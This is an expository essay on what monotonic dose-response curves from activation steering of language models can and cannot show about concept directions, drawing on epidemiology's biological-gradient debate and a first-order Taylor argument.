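# What a Monotonic Dose-Response Does and Does Not Prove About a Concept Direction

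## Concept directions, steering doses and the claims a response curve is used to support

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. The researcher takes a vector, a list of numbers that supposedly represents a concept such as honesty or formality, and adds a multiple of it to the activations. If the vector represents formality, adding it should make the output more formal, and subtracting it should make the output more casual.

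Researchers usually add the vector at several strengths and plot the model's behaviour against them, much as pharmacologists draw a dose-response curve for a drug. They may draw several quite different conclusions from a steadily rising curve, including that the vector is the model's own representation of the concept. Whether the curve supports a conclusion depends on which conclusion it is, how the researchers built the vector, how much of it they added and what they measured.

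### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that perform the same kinds of calculation with different weights. The weights stay fixed after training. For each text, every layer computes a new set of numbers for each token, called the token's activations.

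A transformer carries one vector for each token through all its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes this sum as input and adds its own output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

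Each layer only adds to a running sum, so a vector that a researcher inserts at layer 13 stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer can respond to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual entries of the vector have no special status. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are particular mixtures of entries. The idea that high-level concepts correspond to such directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and much of the steering literature starts from it.

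### Building a concept direction

The best-known way to compute a concept direction is to record the activations at one layer for texts that show the concept and texts that do not, average each group, and take the difference between the two averages.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, turned this into the method now known as CAA. Their examples came in pairs. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. One question, for a behaviour called corrigibility (accepting correction or modification by people), asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. For N pairs the direction is

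v = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation at the answer letter that shows the behaviour and hᵢ⁻ the activation at the other letter. Topic and wording are the same on both sides, so they should largely cancel. Averaging over hundreds of pairs then reduces the noise.

The vector contains whatever differs systematically between the two groups of examples, which may include more than the concept. If the honest examples are also more formal, the vector will contain formality too. The vector also depends on the choice of negative examples. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) distinguishes negatives that express the opposite concept from negatives picked at random, and the two choices can give different vectors under the same name.

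There are other ways to find a direction. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and used its weights. Whatever the method, a "concept direction" is a vector that someone claims corresponds to a concept, and calling it one is not evidence that the claim is true.

### The steering equation and the size of a dose

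Steering itself is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the concept direction, and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α adds the direction, a negative α subtracts it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The altered activation h′ then passes through the remaining layers as usual. In CAA, the addition happens at every token position after the user's prompt.

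On its own, α says little about how hard the push is, because that also depends on how long v is and how long the activations are. (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore divides one length by the other to get a relative dose:

relative dose = |α| × ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the direction and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Take a vector of length 5 with α = 2. The added vector has length 10. If the activation has length 50, the relative dose is 10/50, or 0.2. Should the two happen to lie at right angles, a push of that size turns the activation by about 11 degrees.

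At a layer where activations have length 200, adding the same vector with α = 2 gives a relative dose of only 0.05. Restoring the relative dose to 0.2 would require α = 8. In one experiment, Raj held the relative dose at 0.20 and calculated α separately for seven depths in each of four models.

Correcting for the activation's length can change a study's conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that one unit of raw coefficient equals between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation's length across the Qwen3 models, with no orderly relation to model size. Larger models looked steadily easier to steer when steering was measured in raw units, with a simple readout and a fixed layer and strength. Correcting any one of those choices removed the trend.

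Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, met the same difficulty in comparing ordinary chat with agent tasks, where the model works through several steps with tools. Pinto summarised each curve by its midpoint, the dose at which the response is halfway between its two extremes. From chat to agent use, the midpoint fell by 886 units for Gemma-3-12B and by about 12 for one Qwen2.5-7B curve. The proportional drops were nearly identical, since the agent midpoint was 62 or 63 per cent of the chat midpoint in both models.

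### Readouts and monotonic curves

Researchers must also choose a number to measure the response, called the readout. Panickssery and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to the answer letter matching the behaviour, and also had GPT-4 score free-form answers from 1 to 10. Wu and colleagues, steering toward concepts such as Paris, used the log-probability of Paris-related tokens minus that of tokens for a control such as Tokyo. Cho and colleagues used an error rate on factual questions.

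A response is monotonic if the readout never reverses direction as α rises over the tested range, though the curve may bend or flatten. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, Panickssery and colleagues recorded average probabilities of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 for the corrigible answer at α = −1, 0 and +1, which is a monotonic response. The response for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, was not monotonic, because the probability rose from 0.56 to 0.63 and then fell to 0.60.

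Whether a behaviour responds monotonically can depend on the experimental setup. Hallucination, or making things up, rose monotonically in the same experiment, from 0.42 to 0.54 to 0.78. The pattern reversed when Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had another model grade their free-form answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy now rose monotonically (1.35, 2.29, 2.77), while hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The models, doses and readouts all differ between the two studies, so it is hard to say which caused the change. The claim that "hallucination responds monotonically" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the setup.

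Whether a response curve is monotonic can depend on the range of doses tested. Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small for open-ended text because larger ones made the writing worse. Wu and colleagues set doses relative to activation length and saw the effect rise, peak and then fall as stronger steering degraded the output. A sweep of the same direction that stopped before the peak would have given a monotonic curve.

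The effect at a single dose also cannot represent the whole curve. Pinto computed the ratio of the steering effect in agent tasks to the effect in chat for five combinations of model and steering task. In all five, steering looked stronger in agent tasks than in chat at one dose and weaker at another.

### Five claims that a curve might support

Researchers use a monotonic curve to support at least five claims, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

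1. The output responds to the dose.
2. The output responds more to this direction than to comparable ones.
3. What changes is the concept, and not something correlated with it.
4. This direction, and no other, carries the effect.
5. The model itself uses this direction when it handles the concept.

The evidence in the later sections bears on these claims separately, and support for one often leaves the next untouched.

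Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along their correctness direction while it answered 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. As α increased from −5 to +5, the error rate fell monotonically from 0.61 to 0.52. Without steering, it was 0.56.

A monotonic curve shows almost directly that the output responds to the dose. The researchers set α themselves, so no hidden factor could have produced both the dose and the errors. This is causal evidence of the kind that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, class as interventional, meaning that researchers change one thing and see whether another changes. In their terms, the vector is a "control handle". Testing more doses strengthens this claim, because many readings are unlikely to fall in order by chance. Three readings in random order would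 rise throughout one time in six, and nine would do so one time in 362,880.

Testing more doses cannot show that the effect is specific to the concept direction, because a model may react to any sufficiently large perturbation. If many unrelated directions of comparable strength would cause the same change, it is a generic perturbation effect. To rule this out, researchers have to apply other vectors at the same doses, typically random ones or ones orthogonal to the concept direction.

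Even if the direction beats its rivals, the error rate might have fallen because the vector made the model more cautious, and caution helps on questions full of misconceptions. That would be an off-target effect, a change caused by something in the vector other than the intended concept. Joshi and colleagues give the example of honesty and formality. If the two occur together in the contrasting examples, the data fit either label equally well, and only examples that separate them can show which label is correct.

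Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correlate with 171 human emotion concepts, and adding them changes the model's behaviour. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that these directions may instead track the kinds of situation that people describe in emotional language. Steering should work under either account, so a smoother or steeper steering curve would not favour one over the other.

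A direction can outperform every control vector in an experiment without being unique, because untested directions might work just as well. The residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 dimensions, which leaves room for many such directions. Raj, whose directions did outperform their controls, states that this does not make them unique representations of the behaviours. Cho and colleagues swept one direction at one layer, and they say the sweep cannot show how many dimensions the mechanism occupies.

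The claim that the model uses the direction is about how it computes without steering. An added vector may push the activations somewhere they never go in ordinary use, or affect the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Detecting the concept in the activations does not show that the model uses the direction either. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that mark a concept's presence in text but suppress the concept when researchers add them.

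*Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and influential treatment of the subject, calls for other experiments besides dose sweeps. Manipulation experiments, which include dose sweeps, stimulate or suppress an activity pattern and measure the effect. Termination experiments remove the pattern and check whether performance suffers. Recovery experiments remove the concept and then put the pattern back.

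The five claims are not strictly ordered. For example, the claim about use can be true even if the claim about uniqueness is false, because a model could use this direction along with several others.

In practice, these claims are often mixed together. Cho and colleagues call their direction "causally load-bearing" based on the sweep and its controls, and in their introduction they call it "sufficient and necessary". The second description also relies on an experiment in which they erased the direction and a classifier could no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones. That result shows that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness from the activations, but not that the model needs it to answer. The body of the paper keeps most of these distinctions, but someone who reads only the summary could easily miss them.

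Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often claims about model internals go beyond their evidence. They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what each claim's method can establish. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This figure is rough, because language models did most of the labelling and the sample was not a formal one. The researchers blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad experiments. Verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" have no agreed causal meaning in the field, so "the model represents honesty" can be used to report that the output changed when someone increased α.

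## The biological gradient in epidemiology and how far it carries over to steering

Epidemiologists were debating dose-response curves decades before anyone steered a language model. They usually have to study the causes of disease without experiments, since they can't, for example, assign people to smoke for thirty years. They therefore needed other ways to judge whether an association was causal. One was to look for a response that rises with the dose, which they call a biological gradient.

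### Hill's nine viewpoints

The classic statement of the biological gradient is in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), an address by Austin Bradford Hill to a new section of the Royal Society of Medicine. Hill, a medical statistician and a pioneer of the randomised clinical trial, asked when doctors may conclude that an association is causal, and proposed nine features of the association to consider.

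| Viewpoint | What Hill looked for, with an example |
|---|---|
| Strength | A large association: chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer about 200 times as often as workers not specially exposed to tar or mineral oils |
| Consistency | The same result from different people, places and methods: 36 inquiries linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | An effect on particular people and diseases: nickel refiners had too many cancers of the lung and nose, but not of other sites |
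| Temporality | The cause comes first: does a diet lead to a disease, or does the early disease change the diet? |
| Biological gradient | More exposure, more disease: lung cancer deaths rise with daily cigarettes |
| Plausibility | A mechanism that fits current biology, though Hill would not insist on one |
| Coherence | No serious conflict with known facts about the disease |
| Experiment | Someone acts on the suspected cause, for example by reducing dust in a workshop, and the disease becomes rarer |
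| Analogy | A similar cause has a similar effect: after thalidomide, doctors would accept slighter evidence against another drug in pregnancy |

Hill offered these nine viewpoints as aids to judging whether some other explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect does. He did not mean them as a checklist, and he thought that none of them was indispensable or could settle the matter.

Hill illustrated the gradient with smoking. The annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among doctors who did not smoke, 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked 25 or more. Hill thought this rise added "a very great deal" to the simpler fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. If light smokers had died of it more often than heavy smokers, smoking might still have been the cause,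 but the explanation would have had to be more complicated.

The rise in lung cancer with the number of cigarettes smoked matters because it is hard to explain by another cause. If smoking were harmless and something else in smokers' lives caused their lung cancer, that factor would have to be more common or more intense in light smokers than in non-smokers, and increase again with each step up in cigarettes. Hill made this point when discussing strength of association, arguing that a rival cause would need to be closely linked both with smoking and "with the amount of smoking", and so ought to be easy to detect. If nobody could find one, he felt entitled to dismiss a critic who merely insisted that it might exist.

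### How a confounder produces a gradient

A confounder, a factor that affects both the exposure and the disease, can often meet Hill's requirement too. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) reassesses Hill's viewpoints with a deliberately simplified example in which overcrowded housing leads people to drink more and also spreads active tuberculosis. If overcrowding rises in step with drinking, tuberculosis will too, even if alcohol has no effect on the disease.

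A line of algebra shows how clean the resulting curve can be. Let A be alcohol consumption and C overcrowding, and suppose that C = kA. If the risk of tuberculosis depends on overcrowding alone, then

risk = r₀ + mC = r₀ + mkA

where r₀ is the risk without overcrowding and m is the extra risk per unit of it. Plotted against alcohol, the risk is a perfectly straight rising line, although A has no effect of its own.

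*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the real example of Down syndrome, which becomes more frequent with birth rank, so a fourth child is more likely to have it than a first. The cause is not birth rank but the mother's age, since mothers are older when they have later children and the risk rises as they get older.

Murad, Verbeek and colleagues (2023) argue in *GRADE guidance 38* that such cases should be common. A confounder produces a gradient if it has its own gradient with the disease and is closely associated with the exposure. The first condition will usually hold because a confounder is a cause of the disease, and the second is nearly part of the definition of a confounder. Many ordinary confounders therefore pass Hill's demanding test. Detecting a confounder does not always help either. People who eat more red meat differ in many other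 dietary habits, and Murad and colleagues do not treat the gradient between red meat and heart disease as a reason to raise their confidence.

Murad and colleagues use coffee as their main example. In a 1981 study, people who drank one or two cups a day had 2.1 times the risk of pancreatic cancer of people who drank none. The risk was 2.8 times as high for three or four cups and 3.2 times as high for five or more. Later studies, which followed people forward in time, found no causal relation. Murad and colleagues attribute the 1981 result to smoking. Smokers drink more coffee, and smoking raises the risk of pancreatic cancer by a factor of 1.5 at 10 cigarettes a day, 1.9 at 20, 2.0 at 30 and 2.1 at 40.

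On those figures, smoking cannot fully explain the association. Even if every heavy coffee drinker smoked 40 cigarettes a day and no abstainer smoked at all, smoking would multiply the risk by only 2.1, well short of 3.2. Chance or some further bias must have contributed. Finding this out requires a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong the confounder would have to be, because the shape of the coffee curve doesn't reveal it.

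Murad and colleagues state that a gradient "does not make confounding less likely", citing work by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. In *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, Rosenbaum (2004) observes that advice to look for a dose-response relationship is typically informal and qualitative. He proposes using a number instead, the design sensitivity, to measure how much a given strategy helps to distinguish a causal effect from hidden bias. On this approach, a gradient's value as evidence varies between studies, so researchers have to work it out for each one.

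### Real causes without a steady gradient

A gradient can also be missing when the cause is real. Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, causes a vaginal cancer, but the data show a single jump in risk rather than a steady rise. Rothman and Greenland suggest that all the doses doctors gave may have been large enough to produce the maximum effect. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, mentions inhaled corticosteroids, which presumably help people with asthma, although a trial of different doses found no dose-response relationship with lung function. In some systems a low dose stimulates a response and a high dose inhibits it, a pattern called hormesis. Fedak, Bernal and colleagues (2015), in *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century*, consider the monotonic curve too simple to describe most causal relationships.

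Coarse measurement can hide a change of direction in a dose-response curve. Death rates are higher among people who never drink than among moderate drinkers, and highest among heavy drinkers, which gives a J-shaped curve. Some studies report only a rise, and Rothman and Greenland say this may be because their categories were too broad to separate moderate drinkers from abstainers. A steering sweep with three widely spaced coefficients could miss a dip in the same way.

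Rothman and Greenland conclude that a monotonic association is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. A non-monotonic curve refutes only causal hypotheses that predict a monotonic one. Höfler reaches a similar view by counting comparisons. Because k exposure levels give k − 1 separate effects relative to the lowest level, a gradient is evidence about a theory that predicts all of those effects, but it lends little support to a theory that predicts none of them.

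Dose data can be very informative when rival theories predict different patterns. Women who took oestrogen had more cancer of the womb lining, and some researchers suspected a detection effect, in which bleeding caused by oestrogen sent women to a doctor, who found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. That theory predicted the highest risk in women who had only recently started, because the bleeding tends to begin early. If oestrogen caused the cancer, risk should have grown with longer use. The association was the same in short-term and long-term users, which matched neither prediction but ruled out detection as the explanation for more than a small fraction of cases.

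### GRADE and the price of a gradient

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely adopted system for rating the certainty of a body of medical evidence. It has four levels, from very low to high. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high, and observational studies start at low. Reviewers may raise observational evidence one level if it shows a dose-response gradient, on the reasoning that a gradient makes confounding less likely.

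Shimonovich and colleagues objected that confounding can easily produce a gradient, so the upgrade may raise the rating of evidence because of the confounding it is supposed to exclude. Murad and colleagues largely accept this objection in their updated guidance. Reviewers must first decide whether the gradient is credible, chiefly by checking the analysis and asking whether confounding could have caused the gradient. They also check whether it appears within studies as well as between them, whether studies agree, and whether other evidence, such as a known mechanism, supports it. They may raise the rating only if they judge the gradient credible, and by at most one level.

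An analysis of the painkiller rofecoxib found a relative risk of heart problems of 1.33 at up to 25 milligrams a day and 2.19 above that. The difference was statistically significant, but Murad and colleagues consider a gradient based on two doses clearly less credible than one based on more. They also say that a gradient does not show that the effect is large.

The upgrade for a dose-response gradient exists for observational studies. A randomised trial starts at the top of the evidence scale because randomisation has already dealt with confounding. This matters for steering because steering is also an experiment.

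### What researchers gain by setting the dose

The researcher chooses α, so no outside factor can raise both the dose and the response, as overcrowding raised both drinking and tuberculosis. The researcher also adds the vector before the model produces its answer, so the order of events is certain.

Steering has an advantage over a randomised trial. Höfler defines the causal effect of an exposure on one person as the difference between that person's outcomes with and without it. Nobody can observe both, so trials compare averages between groups of different people. A language model can process the same prompt at α = 0 and at α = 5. If the researchers hold the random choices in text generation fixed, the whole difference between the two outputs comes from adding the vector. With 11 doses, including α = 0, they get ten such comparisons with the baseline for every prompt.

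A steering experiment gives much better evidence than Hill had about smoking, at least for the claim that the output responds to the dose. But that advantage comes mostly from the experimental design rather than the gradient. Hill valued a gradient as a defence against common causes, which steering would exclude even if it compared only a single dose with zero. Further doses are still useful because they show how the response varies with dose and make a chance result less likely.

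### The impure treatment

It is still uncertain what the researcher added. Rothman and Greenland describe an experiment on the old theory that swamp gas causes malaria. Suppose health officials drain the swamps in some areas and leave them in others. Malaria falls in the drained areas, as the theory predicts. The theory is still wrong, because mosquitoes transmit malaria and draining a swamp removes their breeding grounds along with the gas.

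Officials could vary the dose in the experiment by draining a quarter of the swamps in one district, half in another and all of them in a third. Malaria would presumably fall further with each step, producing a monotonic curve. The curve would not help them tell whether gas or mosquitoes cause malaria, because both decline as the drained area grows.

A steering vector can be impure in the same way, and the coefficient multiplies everything in it. Take again the honesty vector that also carries formality. Suppose that a judge scores the answers for honesty, and that the score rises in proportion to the dose:

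rise in score = α(a + b)

Let a be the effect of the vector's honesty part on the score at α = 1, and let b be the effect of its formality part, which might raise the score because the judge rates formal prose as more trustworthy. If the score rises by 0.3 per unit of α, the researchers know that a + b = 0.3, but at least three accounts fit that result.

| Account | Rise at α = 1 | Rise at α = 5 | Rise at α = 1 if the formality part is doubled |
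|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty does everything (a = 0.3, b = 0) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Formality does everything (a = 0, b = 0.3) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Formality partly cancels honesty (a = 0.5, b = −0.2) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The three accounts predict the same result at every value of α, so fifty more doses would only measure the combined effect more precisely. One dose of a second vector, with the same honesty component and twice the formality, would distinguish them. The sweep fails because it never changes the ratio of the components, and this is true even if their effects are not additive or the curve bends. In principle, a bend could reveal one component, much as the detection theory made a distinctive prediction based on the timing of the bleeding. But the claims "the vector carries honesty" and "the vector carries formality" seldom lead to such definite predictions about the shape of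 a curve.

Besides formality, the size of the push contributes to the response, and experiments with random vectors measure how much. Measuring the outcome is a separate problem. Even a pure honesty vector could make answers longer, and a judge who prefers long answers would then report more honesty than there is. Höfler notes that randomisation does not protect medical trials from errors in measuring the outcome, and setting α does not protect steering experiments from them either.

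Many of the exposures in Hill's own cases were mixtures. Milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, and Hill was willing to call it the cause of disease "in that sense", although bacteria in the milk did the harm. Workers at the nickel refinery got cancer from an agent that nobody had identified. Cigarette smoke is also a complex mixture, and the doctors' death rates rise with the number of cigarettes and therefore with everything that smokers inhale in proportion to that number. The gradient was excellent evidence that cigarettes cause cancer, but almost no evidence about which compound in them does so.

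### Specificity and experiment do the separating

Two of Hill's other viewpoints deal with ingredients more directly. The first is specificity, which has a poor reputation in epidemiology. Rothman and Greenland call it invalid as a general rule, since one cause can have many effects, as smoking does. But they accept a narrower version from the epidemiologist Noel Weiss, for cases where a hypothesis predicts an effect on one outcome and none on another. In Weiss's example, described by Höfler, bicycle helmets should prevent head injuries but have no effect on injuries to the rest of the body. If helmet wearers also break fewer legs, they are probably more careful riders, and some of the apparent protection for the head may come from that care.

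Epidemiologists now build this idea into studies as a negative control, an outcome that the exposure should not affect but the suspected confounder should. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest head lice for the tuberculosis example, because overcrowding spreads lice and drinking does not. If drinkers still have more lice after the researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment was inadequate, and the link with tuberculosis is suspect too.

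The counterpart in steering is to measure more than the target. Researchers testing an honesty vector can also score formality, length and arithmetic accuracy. Requiring those other scores to stay exactly the same would be too strict. When Hill faced a similar objection, that smoking appeared to raise death rates from many causes, he pointed out that the increase was 900 to 1,000 per cent for lung cancer but perhaps 10, 20 or 50 per cent for other causes. An honesty vector that changes honesty a great deal and formality slightly is a comparable case.

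A control of this kind tests only the rival explanation it was chosen for. Finding no extra lice makes overcrowding a less likely explanation, but it is little evidence against others. Similarly, unchanged arithmetic scores make general damage to the model a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out a more formal tone, which would probably not affect arithmetic.

Negative controls can also be exposures, which should be unrelated to the real exposure and linked to the disease only through the confounder. Shimonovich and colleagues say these are hard to find. Smoking, air pollution, homelessness and malnutrition all accompany overcrowding, but each is also independently associated with tuberculosis. Steering researchers can generate thousands of control vectors, so they have less reason to publish a curve without one.

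Hill used "experiment" chiefly to mean acting on the suspected cause and seeing whether the disease declines. Steering already does this, but the swamps show that an intervention can combine several changes, just as the exposure it removes can combine several ingredients. The nickel refinery is a milder example. It made certain changes in 1923, and none of the men who started work there afterwards developed cancer of the nose. That is powerful evidence that the old refinery was dangerous, but it does not identify the substance responsible. To isolate an ingredient, the experimenter has to change it while holding the others constant. Health officials could put up mosquito nets and leave the swamp alone. Steering researchers could rebuild the vector from honest and dishonest examples that are equally formal. If the new vector raises the honesty score as much as the old one did, formality was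 not responsible for the increase.

### A handle on behaviour and a variable inside the model

Purifying the vector would not show whether the model itself uses it. Joshi and colleagues explain this gap with computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three levels. The lowest level covers associations, or whether A and B occur together. Interventional evidence, such as a dose sweep, belongs to the middle level. The highest level covers counterfactuals, or whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

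In Pearl's notation, a dose sweep establishes that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

which means that the probabilities of the model's outputs y change when researchers replace the activation h with h + αv. The claim that people usually want to make is that v corresponds to a variable inside the model, one through which the model computes its answer when the concept is involved. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a vector that mixes concepts or exploits a shortcut can satisfy the first statement without the second.

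They compare the general problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look alike and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Joshi and colleagues call hypotheses that no available test can separate an equivalence class. Raising α in finer steps is like weighing the filings on a better scale. The measurement is more precise, but it can't separate the competing hypotheses because they predict the same result.

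How much this matters depends on what the vector is for. Hill cared about prevention, so for him the decisive question was whether disease would become rarer if people changed the environment. He was willing to act before the whole causal chain was known, since waiting would have left people such as the nickel workers at risk. Someone who only wants more formal emails from a chatbot can likewise use a vector that works without knowing why it works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar pragmatic view and answer that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. Draining swamps, for example, prevents malaria even when people do it because they blame swamp gas, but the mistaken theory does harm when they rely on it to try something new, such as venting the gas and leaving the water.

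For the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the vector still works on different kinds of text and that it affects only a limited part of the activation space. Ideally, interventions on it would also combine properly with the model's other computations. If one vector represented honesty and another formality, adding both should make the answers honest and formal, without either vector interfering with the other. A sweep of one vector over one set of prompts tests none of this, however many doses it includes.

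## Theory: why smooth monotonic curves are easy to obtain

A steadily rising curve is probably not strong evidence for a concept direction, because basic calculus suggests that other directions easily produce one too. Over a small enough range of doses, adding almost any vector to the activations will move a smooth readout steadily up or down. Vectors differ mainly in how steep the curve is and how large the dose can get before the curve reverses.

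### The slope at zero

Take one prompt and one layer, and let R(h) be the readout when the activation at that layer is h. R might be the log-probability of a formal reply minus that of a casual one. The gradient of R, written g, lists how fast R changes as each entry of h increases. Adding αv changes entry i by αvᵢ, which changes R by roughly αgᵢvᵢ. Adding up all the entries gives

R(h + αv) = R(h) + α(g · v) + terms in α², α³ and so on

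where g · v, the dot product, equals the length of g times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. For small α the later terms hardly matter, so the curve is close to a straight line with slope g · v. The line is flat only if v lies exactly at right angles to g. A vector drawn at random has essentially no chance of that, and its slope is as likely to be positive as negative. It will therefore give a locally monotonic curve almost every time, and a curve going the way the researcher wanted half the time.

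This approximation is standard in steering research. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses it to derive steering vectors and bounds the error using Taylor's theorem. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses it only as motivation, to explain why steering one feature moves others, and tests experimentally which predictors work.

How far the curve stays monotonic depends on how fast its slope changes. If the slope changes by at most K per unit of α, it cannot reach zero until |α| is at least |g · v|/K. With a slope of 0.10 at α = 0 and K = 0.02, the curve must be monotonic from α = −5 to α = +5. With a slope of 0.01 and the same K, it is guaranteed to be monotonic only from −0.5 to +0.5, though it may well stay monotonic over a wider range.

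The argument requires a smooth readout. Probabilities and log-probabilities are usually smooth. An error rate jumps whenever an answer flips between right and wrong, but averaging over hundreds of questions makes each jump small. For a readout averaged over many prompts, g is the average of the individual prompts' gradients.

### What five rising doses are worth

Five readings of independent noise would be in strictly rising order 1 time in 120, because five numbers have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. A researcher may therefore think that five rising readings justify odds of 120 to 1 against noise.

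Those odds compare the concept direction with noise, but noise is seldom the serious alternative. The readings all come from one smooth curve, so they are not independent. Once the readout has risen between α = 0 and α = 2, its value at α = 1 will probably lie in between, whatever the vector represents. If the doses stay within the nearly straight part of the curve, a random vector produces five rising readings about half the time. A working concept direction nearly always produces them, so the result favours it over a random vector by only about 2 to 1.

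Increasing the number of doses to nine makes noise a far less likely explanation for a steadily rising readout, but leaves the odds against a random vector at 2 to 1. Those odds also depend on the researcher having fixed the vector's sign before the sweep, as happens when the average of the casual examples is subtracted from the average of the formal ones. If the researcher instead reverses the vector after seeing the readout fall, any vector with a slope will pass.

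### Steepness separates vectors better than shape does

Random vectors nearly always have a nonzero slope, but usually a very small one. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a fixed one has an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)). For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.0125. A vector whose cosine with the gradient is 0.3 would have a slope about 24 times that of a typical random vector of the same length.

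If the first vector produces some change at a relative dose of 0.1, the random one would need a relative dose of 2.4 to produce the same change, assuming the straight-line approximation still held. It probably would not, because the added vector would be more than twice as long as the activation itself. A random vector is extremely unlikely to have a cosine of 0.3, which is about 19 standard deviations from the average for random vectors.

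A steep slope is therefore evidence that the vector is unusual, but it shows only that the vector lines up with the gradient of the readout. Among vectors of a given length, the one that points along the gradient gives the steepest slope, and a researcher can compute it without any examples of the concept. Suppose the readout is the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Tokyo". A vector that promotes the word "Paris" would give a very steep curve even if it had nothing to do with the city.

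*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) provides evidence that this alignment governs the slope in practice. Billa built difference-of-means vectors for tasks with one-word answers, such as completing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". Billa then passed each vector through the model's unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token, to see which words the vector promotes directly. The higher the target word's score, the more steering tended to raise that word's probability, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 across three models.

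The same experiments show that a model can hold information about an answer in a form that steering can barely change. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained nonlinear classifier could recover the next item in a sequence from layer 5 more than 90 per cent of the time. Steering toward a target item had almost no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24. A flat curve at layer 13 would therefore have been weak evidence that the information was absent.

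### Splitting the response by sign

Doses of both signs allow a researcher to separate two parts of the response. For a dose of size a,

odd part = [R(a) − R(−a)] / 2

sign-symmetric part = [R(a) + R(−a)] / 2 − R(0)

The odd part changes sign when the researcher subtracts the vector instead of adding it, while the sign-symmetric part stays the same. In the expansion above, the α term is odd and the α² term is sign-symmetric.

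In an invented example, a formality score is 0.50 without steering, 0.62 at α = +1 and 0.46 at α = −1. The odd part of the effect is (0.62 − 0.46)/2 = 0.08, and the sign-symmetric part is (0.62 + 0.46)/2 − 0.50 = 0.04. The rise of 0.12 at α = +1 is the sum of the two, so a third of it does not depend on sign. The three scores still increase with α. Someone who tested only positive doses would have attributed the full 0.12 to the direction.

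The relative sizes of the odd and sign-symmetric parts vary widely across published results. In the Llama 2 corrigibility result, the odd part is 0.19 and the sign-symmetric part is 0.07. Raj's hallucination scores rose about equally in both directions, so the change is almost entirely sign-symmetric. For sycophancy in the same study, the odd part is 0.71 and the sign-symmetric part is −0.23, so the sign-symmetric part reduced the rise at positive doses.

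Splitting the response into odd and symmetric parts does not reliably separate the concept's effect from damage. A random vector also has an odd part, because its linear effect changes sign with α. A symmetric part can come from the scale used to measure the response. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of an answer, log[p/(1 − p)], by 1 at α = +1 and lowers them by 1 at α = −1. An answer with a starting probability of 0.20 then goes to 0.40 at α = +1 and 0.08 at α = −1. The symmetric part is about 0.04 on the probability scale but zero on the log-odds scale.

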